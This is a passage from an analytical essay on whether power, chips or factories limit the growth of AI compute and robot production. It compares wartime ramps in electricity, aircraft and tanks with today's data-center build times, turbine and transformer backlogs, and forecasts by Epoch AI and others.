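| Lower losses on power lines | about 4 |
| Clocks set an hour ahead | about 1.5 |
| Sharing power between utilities | 1.25 |

The largest saving came from factories' longer hours. A factory that draws 1 megawatt (MW) for eight hours a day uses 8 megawatt-hours. If it adds two shifts, it uses 24, but the utility still needs only 1 MW of capacity to serve it.

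Utilities also took a risk by reducing their reserves, the spare capacity they keep for breakdowns and unexpected demand, from 14 GW (about 36% of capacity) to 9 GW (18%).

The saving from power lines is doubtful. In the U.S. Census Bureau's figures, losses and unaccounted use stayed at about 10% of the total.

From February 1942 the whole country kept its clocks an hour ahead all year, a policy called War Time. In winter, demand peaked in the late afternoon, when homes turned on their lights before factories and offices had closed. Moving the clocks separated the two loads. Kroneberg (1945), an engineer writing about utilities in the Southwest, estimated that this cut peak demand by about 10%. However, he put the capacity saved in the region at 250 MW, or about 5% of the total. The lower figure is closer to the national estimate.

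Sharing power mattered more in some regions than it did nationally. In 1942 the War Production Board asked the utilities of California, Arizona and Nevada to run their plants as a single system. With linked grids, a utility short of power could draw on a neighbor's spare capacity, and the region could use all its hydropower before burning oil. This let the utilities postpone 715 MW of planned capacity. Their sales nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944, while their generating capacity grew by only 25%.

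Utilities found similar savings in transformers, which raise voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it for safe use. Southern California Edison normally kept one spare for every three transformers in use. During the war it collected spares from different sites and combined them into working sets of three. Adding fans could raise a transformer's capacity by 25 to 33%, but it made the voltage less stable.

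### Dams and turbines

Much of the new capacity came from projects that the government had started for other reasons. Construction of the Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State began in 1933 as a Depression relief and irrigation project, and the dam first delivered power in 1941. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power agency founded in 1933, completed 12 dams from 1940 to 1944 (Carter and Chambers, *Dams and hydroelectric power plants owned by the federal government*).

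Adding generators to an existing dam was quicker. In November 1943 new units started at Grand Coulee and at Wilson Dam in Alabama, a First World War project, according to generator records from FERC, the federal energy regulator. Some new dams also took less than eight years. The TVA built Douglas Dam in Tennessee in about 13 months, starting in early 1942, with crews and equipment from its earlier projects.

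Utilities could probably have expanded faster if the Navy had not needed so many turbines. Manufacturers built about 50 GW of power equipment in four years. About 30 GW went to the Navy, more than 7.5 GW to merchant ships, and only about 10 GW to utilities. Generation still grew fastest in 1943, although the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Private Public Utility Construction for United States* shows that private utility construction fell by almost half between November 1941 and February 1943.

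Even urgent replacements relied on diverted equipment. In late 1942 the government took two 42.5 MW generators from a plant in Long Beach, California, for an ally that had lost a large power station. Southern California Edison replaced them with an 80 MW machine that a manufacturer had started building for a canceled project in the Midwest. Removing the old units and installing the new one took about 10 months.

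J. A. Krug, who helped run the War Production Board's power program, said he knew of no plant delayed by a lack of electricity. Krug had an interest in saying so, but the record supports his claim better than it would support a similar claim about metals or machine tools.

The United States also has some slack today. Its roughly 1,300 GW of capacity generates about 4,400 billion kWh a year, a little under 40% of the maximum, which is close to the figure for 1939. But much of that capacity is solar and wind, which operators can't run for longer hours, and utilities already share power over large regions. The wartime gain of 40% in output per unit of capacity is therefore too high a forecast for the modern grid.

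### From site to start-up

The table lists the main steps in building a data center, with rough times. The times for the building and chips come from Epoch AI.

| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The developer buys land and gets permits | 6–18 months |
| Grid connection | The utility studies the new load, then builds lines and a substation | 1–7 years |
| Transformers and switchgear | Factories make the equipment that lowers the voltage and cuts off faults | 1–3 years |
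| Building | Crews put up the shell and install cables and pipes | 1–2 years |
| Cooling | Crews install chillers, pumps and liquid cooling | 6–12 months, mostly during construction |
| Chips | The company orders and receives its servers | about 6 months |
| Start-up | Engineers test the power, cooling and network under load | 1–3 months |

These steps overlap. Suppose transformers take 30 months to arrive and a building takes 18. A developer that orders the transformers on the first day can start building a year later and have both ready in month 30. If it waits 12 months for permits before ordering, it will not have power until month 42. Ordering early saves a year, but the developer may end up with expensive equipment and nowhere to put it. Operation Warp Speed took a similar risk when it paid for vaccine factories during the trials.

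Larger sites usually take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates one to three years for a data center of more than a gigawatt and two to three years for a large power plant, although US plants of 100 to 1,000 MW have historically taken two to six years.

### Colossus and the gigawatt sites

The best-known example of a quickly built data center is Colossus, which Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. xAI installed 100,000 H100 chips in 122 days. A project of that size would typically take one to two years.

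xAI saved time by skipping the slowest steps. It used an empty appliance factory instead of putting up a building, and it rented mobile chillers. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, 100,000 H100s need about 140 MW, but the local utility could at first supply only about 8 MW. xAI made up the difference with gas turbines on trailers and added batteries to smooth out sudden changes in the chips' power demand. A new substation with 150 MW of grid power did not open until 2025.

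The 122 days, like the five days for the Robert E. Peary, don't include work that other people had already done. The factory and the turbines existed, and Nvidia had chips to deliver. Few empty factories could hold a gigawatt of AI chips, and the supply of rental turbines is limited.

OpenAI's Abilene site, which the developer Crusoe is building, is more typical. Construction began in mid-2024, and the first buildings were running by September 2025, about 15 months later. Crusoe aimed to reach 1.2 GW in 2026.

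Colossus started much sooner, but Abilene's plan adds power faster. Colossus's 140 MW in four months averages 35 MW a month, and Abilene's planned 1.2 GW in 24 months averages 50 MW a month.

Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will take longer. Epoch AI expects it to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. The local utility is building three new gas plants for it, with the last due around the end of 2029. At that scale, the schedule depends at least as much on the power plants as on the data center.

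### Turbines, transformers and connections

The clearest shortage is of gas turbines. GE Vernova's backlog grew from 100 GW to 116 GW in the second quarter of 2026, and the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy's backlog was close to 70 GW after 15 GW of new orders in one quarter. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports lead times of three years or more.

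GE Vernova has been expanding toward an output of about 20 GW of turbines a year. At that rate, its backlog would take almost six years to fill. However, its backlog totals have usually included reserved production slots as well as firm orders, and the customers waiting for turbines are all over the world, many of them utilities.

*Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Sonal Patel, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are all increasing gas turbine production, and that the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market. But turbine makers have a reason to be cautious, because they expanded for a US boom around 2000 and orders then collapsed.

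The industry is also much smaller relative to the grid it serves than it was in the 1940s. American manufacturers then built about 12 GW of power equipment a year, almost a third of the country's utility capacity in 1939. GE Vernova's 20 GW a year is about 1.5% of US capacity today. Solar panels and batteries partly offset this, because factories can make them much faster.

Large transformers are also scarce. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks in mid-2025. Workers wind and insulate the copper coils for each unit largely by hand, and many buyers want their own design. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030, or only about 1.1x a year. *AI's power crunch hits Taiwan* (Li, 2026) reported in August that demand is also rising for other equipment, including battery backup, liquid cooling and the chips that control power inside data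 centers.

Connecting a data center to the grid can take even longer than getting the equipment. The utility has to check whether the data center would overload its lines, and it may have to build new lines across land with many owners. In northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else, the utility warned in 2024 that the largest new customers might wait up to seven years. New power plants wait in a separate queue, and those that started up in recent years had typically waited about five years.

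Queues overstate real demand, because a developer may apply in several places for a single data center. But speculative applications don't fully explain the power shortage. A December 2025 auction for power in 2027 and 2028 left PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, 6.6 GW short of its reliability target.

Skilled workers can't be trained quickly either. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four to five years, about twice as long as building a large data center. During the war, aircraft companies got around a similar shortage by splitting skilled jobs into simple ones. Data center builders can partly do the same by assembling electrical rooms in factories, but licensed electricians still have to connect them on site.

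Local opposition has grown with the size of the projects. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks these disputes, counted $98 billion of US projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. In Memphis, residents and environmental groups objected to pollution from xAI's turbines, many of which had run for months without air permits. Building as fast as xAI did can make the next site harder to approve.

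### Ways around the grid

Companies can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. If they can't get large turbines, they can buy smaller ones, piston engines or fuel cells, which come from different factories. Some suppliers also convert old airliner engines into generators. These machines often use more fuel or cost more per kilowatt than a large gas plant, but an AI company may accept that to start a year sooner.

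Batteries don't generate power, but they can charge at night and supply a data center for a few hours when demand on the rest of the grid is highest. That can be enough, because grids are usually short of power for only a small part of the year.

Flexible demand uses the same slack without batteries. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could take 76 GW of new load if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity when demand was highest. War Time also worked by reducing the peak. The estimate is optimistic for any particular site because it covers generating capacity but not overloaded local lines. An AI company also loses money whenever its chips are idle, though a short pause costs much less than a year's wait for power.

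The federal government has also kept old power plants open. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered a coal plant in Michigan to keep running, eight days before it was due to close. The department relied on a law that allows temporary orders during a war or an emergency. *The President and the Power Grid* calls the order unprecedented in several ways and describes lawsuits over whether it was justified and who should pay. Keeping a plant open is the fastest way to have an extra gigawatt, but the number of old plants is limited, and many need costly repairs.

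### American and Chinese additions

China adds about ten times as much generating capacity each year as the United States. The figures below are rounded from government statistics. The US figures, from the EIA, include batteries but cover only utility-scale plants, so they exclude rooftop solar. The Chinese figures appear to exclude batteries.

| Year | United States, GW | Of which batteries, GW | China, GW |
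|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49 | 10 | about 430 |
| 2025 | 53 | 15 | about 540 |
| 2026 | 86 (planned) | 24 | – |

China's total generating capacity grew about 1.16x in 2025, while US utilities' capacity grew no more than 1.06x in any year of the war. More than half of the new Chinese capacity was solar, which produces much less electricity over a year than a coal or nuclear plant of the same rating.

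Electricity use gives a fairer comparison. China used about 500 billion kWh more in 2025 than the year before, an average of 57 GW. All the AI chips sold worldwide in 2025 needed 11 to 19 GW. China could have powered them all with a third or less of the electricity it added, but it could not make or buy enough chips.

### How many gigawatts the chips need

The power needed for new AI chips grows more slowly than their computing power, because newer chips do more computation per watt. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included. Nvidia's B200, which came out about two years later, needs about 0.83 kilowatts for the same number of operations per second. If that trend continues and new compute grows 2.5x a year, the power needed for each year's new chips will grow about 1.9x a year.

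The next table applies this rate to the 11 to 19 GW of 2025. It assumes three-quarters of the chips go to the United States, roughly the US share of the large AI clusters Epoch AI has tracked.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for the year's new AI chips, world, GW | 11–19 | 21–37 | 41–71 |
| Power for the US share, GW | 8–14 | 16–28 | 31–53 |

US developers planned to add 86 GW of generating capacity in 2026, but that total overstates how much data center demand the additions could meet, because solar farms can't run day and night as data centers do. Multiplying each source's capacity by its typical rate of use gives a better comparison.

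| Planned US additions, 2026 | Capacity, GW | Typical use | Average output, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43 | 25% | 11 |
| Batteries | 24 | – | 0 |
| Wind | 12 | 35% | 4 |
| Gas | 6 | up to 90% | up to 5 |
| Total | about 86 | – | about 20 |

So new US plants could supply about 20 GW on average, close to what the year's new AI chips need. That leaves little for factories, electric cars or the replacement of old plants. The 20 GW average also overstates the supply on a windless winter night, when the new gas plants would supply about 6 GW and the batteries would run down within hours.

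In 2027 the gap would be wider. To cover 31 to 53 GW, the United States would have to use existing plants more, generate much more power on site, or build clusters abroad. The first two are plausible, since 76 GW of flexible load would cover all of 2027's new demand. But the same slack can be used only once, and it would not cover the new demand of 2026 and 2027 together at the upper end of the range.

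### Does power or silicon set the pace?

Several people who buy or track AI chips have named power as an obstacle. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company's main problem was finding buildings with power, and that it could end up with chips it could not plug in. Liu (2026), in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*, reports that research firms at an October 2026 industry forum listed power, the grid and construction speed among the obstacles to new US data centers.

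C.C. Wei of TSMC gave a different account in January 2026, telling investors that customers had said they were managing their power needs and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. Wei has an interest in describing TSMC's product as scarce, just as Nadella had an interest in explaining why Microsoft was short of capacity, but Dylan Patel's forecast of an EUV shortage supports Wei's claim.

Relative costs support the chipmakers' view. A gigawatt of finished AI capacity costs about $50 billion, and a gas plant of the same size costs perhaps $2.5 billion. Paying twice as much for the power plant would add only 5% to the total, so AI companies can outbid almost anyone for turbines and transformers. There are also many ways to generate electricity, while only one company makes EUV machines. But outbidding other buyers doesn't increase the supply of turbines in the short run, and paying more doesn't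 ensure that a county will approve a power line.

Prices and orders in 2026 suggest that, worldwide, the supply of chips limits AI compute more than power does. Memory and 3 nm wafers are sold out, and buyers would not compete so hard for them if most new chips were going to sit in storage waiting for power. The availability of power determines where chips go and can delay a particular site by years. Power could become the tighter limit in the United States as early as 2027 or 2028, because the power needed for new chips is growing about 1.9x a year and ASML's machines could still support several times the current output of AI chips. If that happens, companies will probably send more chips to countries with spare power before they cut their purchases.

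## How AI forecasts use historical ramp figures

Some forecasters start from the growth rate of a past production ramp instead of analyzing individual bottlenecks. Most of these forecasts are about robots, but the same reasoning applies to chips.

### The acceleration factor

Denain and Rivière compare growth before and after a demand shock. The last column below divides one multiplier by the other.

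| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.65 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |

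Their range of 1.4 to 2.2 covers the first four rows. It leaves out rubber, which started from almost nothing, and drones.

The growth rates after the shock are averages, and growth can vary widely from year to year. US factories built about 330 tanks in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943, an average multiplier of 4.47x a year, but the yearly multipliers were roughly 12x, 6x and 1.2x. Soviet tank output nearly quadrupled in 1942 and did not grow in 1943, for an average of 1.91x a year. Denain and Rivière say that the faster growth can last for years if demand does. The tank figures are weak support for that, although the US Army was already cutting its tank orders by 1943, so lower demand may explain some of the US slowdown.

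To apply the factor to robots, they imagine a demand shock at the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 humanoids a year and output is growing about 2.5x a year. After three years of faster growth, yearly output would be:

200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million

200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ ≈ 33 million

They round this to 10 to 30 million. Their separate count of factories and components gives 5 to 10 million. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of full-speed production. Makers of precision gearboxes would also have to raise their output 10 to 20 times.

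An estimate of 5 to 10 million humanoids corresponds to an acceleration factor of only 1.2 to 1.5. The existing trend would reach about 3 million without any shock, which is the top of the 1.5 to 3 million range that Denain and Rivière call "clearly achievable". Their two methods roughly agree for drones, which workshops can assemble without special factories. The historical factor therefore seems to give too high an estimate when a product needs new factories and scarce parts, as AI chips do.

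Even the component estimate may be too optimistic about hiring. Building ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, about as much as all American airframe plants had at the end of 1943. Denain and Rivière expect 40,000 to 120,000 people to run it, but the airframe plants employed more than 900,000. The robot factory they use as a model is planned to have 500 workers in 70,000 square feet. At that ratio, 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000 workers. Larger factories would probably need fewer workers per square foot, but hiring could still take longer than Denain and Rivière assume.

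### Applying the factor to AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that AI compute sold per quarter is growing 2.5x a year, the same rate as humanoids in the scenario above. The next table applies the acceleration factor from the start of 2026, assuming that the power needed per unit of compute keeps falling by about a quarter each year.

| Acceleration | Annual multiplier | Doubling time, months | New AI compute in 2028 (2025 = 1) | Power for chips added in 2028, GW |
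|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5x | 9 | 16 | 75–130 |
| 1.4 | 3.5x | 7 | 43 | 210–360 |
| 2.2 | 5.5x | 5 | 166 | 800–1,400 |

If every EUV machine in use at the end of 2028 printed only AI chips, the world could make chips for about 100 to 300 GW a year. Growth at the current rate mostly fits within that limit. An acceleration of 1.4 probably doesn't, and an acceleration of 2.2 would require several times more EUV machines than ASML plans to have supplied.

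A forecaster could also use the wartime growth rates without the factor. That requires separating the number of chips from their performance, because the rates for planes and tanks are based on the number of machines. For leading AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6x a year. If the number of chips grew 2.8x a year, like fighters, and performance per chip still grew 1.6x, compute would grow about 4.5x a year.

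This is probably too high, because some of the gain in performance per chip comes from using more silicon. Wafers are a better measure of physical output. AI's use of leading-edge wafers grew 2.2x in 2025, and compute per wafer grew 1.25x. If wafer use grew at the rates in the first four rows of the earlier table, compute would grow by between 2.1x (shells) and 5.6x (US tanks) a year. The current rate of 2.5x is already within that range.

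### Counting the same shock twice

The acceleration factor should multiply a growth rate from before a shock, but AI chips have been in a demand shock since 2023. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled that year.

Demand for AI chips still far exceeds supply. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites TSMC's chief executive as saying in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could make. TSMC reportedly turned down Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for more capacity. By spring 2026, renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, even though much better chips were available.

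Aircraft production shows how large the error could be. Military aircraft output grew 2.5x in 1942. A forecaster who multiplied that by 1.4 to 2.2 would have expected 3.5x to 5.5x growth in 1943, but output grew 1.8x.

Some further acceleration is possible, because the demand shock reached chip factories late. TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, according to CNAS. Much of the growth in AI chip output since then has come from shifting capacity from phones and other products. As the factories ordered in 2025 and 2026 open, total wafer output could grow faster.

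But that may only make up for the end of conversion. Total leading-edge wafer output grew about 1.5x in 2025. Once AI can take no more capacity from other products, total output would have to grow 2.2x a year to keep AI's wafer supply growing at its present rate. That acceleration of almost 1.5 would leave AI compute growing no faster than it does now.

AI could also cause a second demand shock, for example if it could do most office work. Pearl Harbor was a second shock, since the United States had already been rearming for a year and a half. Total munitions output grew 3.0x in 1941 and 3.7x in 1942, an acceleration of 1.2, while growth in the number of aircraft slowed from 3.2x to 2.5x. This is only one case, and the government also stopped car production in 1942, but it suggests that a second shock adds much less than the first.

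### From car plants to a billion robots

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd estimates how many humanoid robots converted car factories could make. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 1,500 kg each, while a humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg. If conversion lost half of the car industry's capacity by weight, the rest could make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years.

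Weight is a poor guide to how much work a product takes to make. Todd expects a mass-produced robot to cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a car, even though it weighs about a twentieth as much. Converting by cost instead of weight, with the same 50% loss, gives 45 million robots a year. At $2,000 each, which Todd thinks is eventually possible, the figure rises to 225 million.

Car plants also don't make the scarcest parts of humanoid robots. By Denain and Rivière's figures, each humanoid has 20 to 40 precision gearboxes, so a billion robots would need at least 20 billion. Manufacturers worldwide make about 17 million gearboxes of the three main types a year. Todd does warn that a missing component could become the bottleneck, and that the ramp would take much longer without car factories. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, output would have to double every year for 17 years to reach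 a billion.

One commenter on Todd's estimate compared it with combat aircraft production, which the commenter thought had grown about tenfold in one to two years and then doubled every year. Output of all US military aircraft grew ninefold from 1939 to 1941, which is close to tenfold growth in two years. It then grew 2.5x in 1942, 1.8x in 1943 and only 1.1x in 1944.

The commenter also suggested that robot production could go from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years, which would require tenfold growth every year. Tenfold growth in one or two years, followed by yearly doubling, would raise output only 80- to 160-fold in five years. Aircraft output actually grew 45-fold. Even heavy bomber output, which started from 61 planes in 1940, grew only fourfold a year through 1944.

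The comparison with all aircraft may be too strict, because humanoid robot production is still tiny and could grow very quickly at first. The lag to peak output may be more useful here than the growth rate. Wartime programs reached peak output three to four years after the buyer committed the money. A very large robot industry in five years is therefore plausible if the robots work well enough, but the lag does not indicate whether peak output would be 45 million robots a year or a billion.

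### How fast could robots build more robots?

Other forecasters estimate how quickly an automated economy could copy itself instead of using wartime growth rates. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), AI first directs human workers, which raises physical output about tenfold. Robots then take over the work, including building more robots. Eventually, very small machines could reproduce even faster.

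The report estimates the initial doubling time for robots in two ways.

- US manufacturing has about $2.10 of physical capital for every dollar of value it adds in a year, so it would take about two years to produce its own worth. Running day and night under better AI management could cut this to a year or less.
- A $100,000 robot that works three shifts at twice an average worker's speed does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories in a hurry raises the doubling time to one or two years, and savings on human office work bring it back to about one.

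Both methods rely heavily on judgment. The report's appendix ends with a slower estimate, a doubling time of "a few years", and notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

The estimate of a tenfold gain from AI-directed labor also looks high compared with wartime gains. It assumes that better direction makes each worker about six times as productive, and that people leaving office jobs double the number of manual workers. In the US aircraft industry, output per worker rose about 2.8-fold by weight in four years, with the help of new equipment. At Boeing's Seattle plant, one of the most successful, it rose 3.4-fold. No industry-wide gain in the wartime record comes close to sixfold, though AI might direct workers much better than wartime managers did.

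A fuller method counts everything that factories need from other industries. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other and what equipment they own. Military planners used such tables after the war to study how fast industry could rearm. Binder estimates that if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested all its output, the economy would double about every year, or in under two years with construction delays.

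Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, so it would first have to shift toward machines. A simple formula shows why this takes time:

years to first doubling = ln(1 + g × k / s) / g

Here *g* is the growth rate of the automated sector, *k* is the capital needed for a dollar of yearly output, and *s* is the share of today's output invested in that sector. With *g* at 0.6 and *k* at 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years if *s* is 13% and 12.5 years if *s* is 0.1%. Investing 130 times less therefore delays the first doubling by eight years but doesn't change the automated sector's eventual growth rate.

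In the detailed model behind Binder's essay, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy makes little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity is the slowest essential industry to grow. Without construction delays, its output takes about four years to double at today's working hours, or 2.4 years if everything runs around the clock. Adding delays of about half a year for buildings, and letting people keep consuming much of the output, raises the round-the-clock figure to four or five years. The next doubling takes about two more years.

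As in the model, machine tools grew much faster than electricity during the war. US machine-tool output doubled about every 14 months, and electricity generation about every six years. But a construction delay of half a year is very short for a power plant, since large ones now take two to three years to build. With a one-year delay, the model's first doubling of electricity takes 5.6 to 6.7 years, so an estimate of four to five years is optimistic unless robots shorten construction a lot from the start.

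Binder argues that this growth would continue even if robots couldn't do a few of the tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. Output could grow this much only if those workers learned the remaining task quickly. During the war, aircraft companies found plenty of beginners but not enough managers and skilled supervisors.

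The method is less useful for AI compute than for the economy as a whole. A table of industries treats all the companies in an industry as interchangeable, so it cannot show a shortage of mirrors at Zeiss. A shortage at one supplier could stall AI chip production even while the machinery industry was doubling in months.

### Does a larger project take longer?

Edelman and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, argued that growth would slow for another reason. They estimated that each tenfold increase in an AI company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Their essay for Epoch AI gives these lead times:

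| Main constraint | Company's investment in compute | Lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | about 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

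OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute at the time, growing about 2.2x a year. That growth rate would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expected longer lead times to delay the cluster to about 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so the lead time itself would grow by only about two years. The delay would reach five years only if investors waited for the results of each expansion before paying for the next. If OpenAI expanded in steps of 2.2x, each wait would be about a third of a year longer than the last. Five waits would add 0.3 + 0.7 + 1.0 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 5.1 years.

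So far, investors have not waited to fund AI compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the company planned to triple its compute spending to about $50 billion in 2026. According to a November summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

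Spending by the largest cloud companies shows no slowdown either. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $156 billion, within 1% of a forecast based on the existing trend, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

These figures are strong evidence against an early slowdown, but they don't test the longest lead times. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute and probably used only 15 to 20% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, so they could grow by renting a larger share. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from a 20% share and their compute kept growing 4x a year while the world total grew 3x, they would use about 80% within five years. They would then have to wait for new fabs.

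The 2026 shortage suggests this wait has already begun for some companies. CNAS reports that long-term contracts can make extra capacity unavailable at any price. So Edelman and Ho were probably right that fabs would become a constraint, but wrong about how cautiously AI companies and their investors would spend before then. They had some doubts themselves, and thought lead times might grow by only four months for each tenfold increase.

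### Which ramps people remember

Forecasts are more likely to include products with famous production ramps. All six cases in Denain and Rivière's table are products whose output rose, and none is a failed program. Their accompanying notes cover a few less similar cases, including satellites and weight-loss drugs.

The table also leaves out the inputs to these products. In the war economy that produced 2.8x growth in fighters, machine tool output grew about 1.8x a year, aluminum 1.7x to 1.8x, and electricity 1.13x. A forecast for AI chips should therefore include cases like machine tools, which are closer to EUV systems than fighters are.

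Choosing only slow cases can mislead too. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, technology journalist Timothy Lee points to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread six years ago but are still uncommon. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots.

Delivery robots are a weak comparison for a demand shock because, according to Lee, their maker had low profit margins. Lee's forecast for humanoids would require production to grow from today's 16,000 a year by about 1.5x a year to reach 100 million in 20 years, or by about 3x a year to reach a billion in 10 years. The 3x rate is faster than US fighter production grew, and it would have to last much longer.

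Ajeya Cotra replies that once a product has a clear trend, as solar panels and batteries do, people should extrapolate it. Extrapolating is reasonable for a few years, but China's solar output, which had grown 1.7x in 2023, was falling by 2025.

### Starting from a trillion dollars

US tank production grew twelvefold in 1941 partly because it started from only 330 tanks. AI companies already spend almost $1 trillion a year on chips and data centers, or nearly 1% of world output. If compute per dollar improves 1.3x a year, increasing compute 3.5x a year would require spending to grow about 2.7x a year. After three years, spending would be roughly $20 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of today's world output. Increasing compute 5.5x a year would bring it to about $75 trillion a year over the same period.

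Wartime governments could move a large part of the economy into arms because they could tax, borrow and ban competing products. AI companies have to attract the money and outbid other buyers. Their lack of these powers may matter less for materials than for money, since higher prices are already moving some materials away from other products. CNAS reports that some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and that analysts expected the computer market to shrink by 11% and the phone market by 13% in 2026.

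### Could AI demand or AI itself speed things up?

Demand for AI might become much larger than any wartime order. According to Epoch AI, it appears to be growing about 10x a year, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models process), while the capacity to serve it grows 3x to 4x. This gap gives suppliers a strong reason to expand, and could support advance orders far down the supply chain. But buyers already want more chips than TSMC can make, so extra demand would do little to raise output until new tools and fabs were ready.

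AI could also make construction and manufacturing faster. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make a ramp 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. This could mean multiplying the annual growth factor by 2 to 10, or fitting 2 to 10 years of growth into one. If output would otherwise grow 2.5x a year, a ramp twice as fast would give 5x a year in the first case and 6.25x in the second. A ramp ten times as fast would give 25x or more than 9,000x. The Samsung engineer's guess of 20 to 30% faster growth is much lower, but it is for less capable AI over only the next two or three years.

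Cotra and Lee debate how automation would affect chip production. Lee doubts that replacing the people in a fab would make it run much faster, because machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra thinks building more fabs would bring the larger gain, and expects AI companies to train AI on experienced workers' unwritten knowledge because it is so valuable. Cotra's argument seems stronger for the current expansion, since TSMC has named construction workers as its main constraint.

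Robots would have to exist in large numbers before they could help much. Denain and Rivière expect robots that build robots to make a difference only after the first waves of production. AI that plans construction or finds faults in wafers could help sooner because it doesn't require building robots first.
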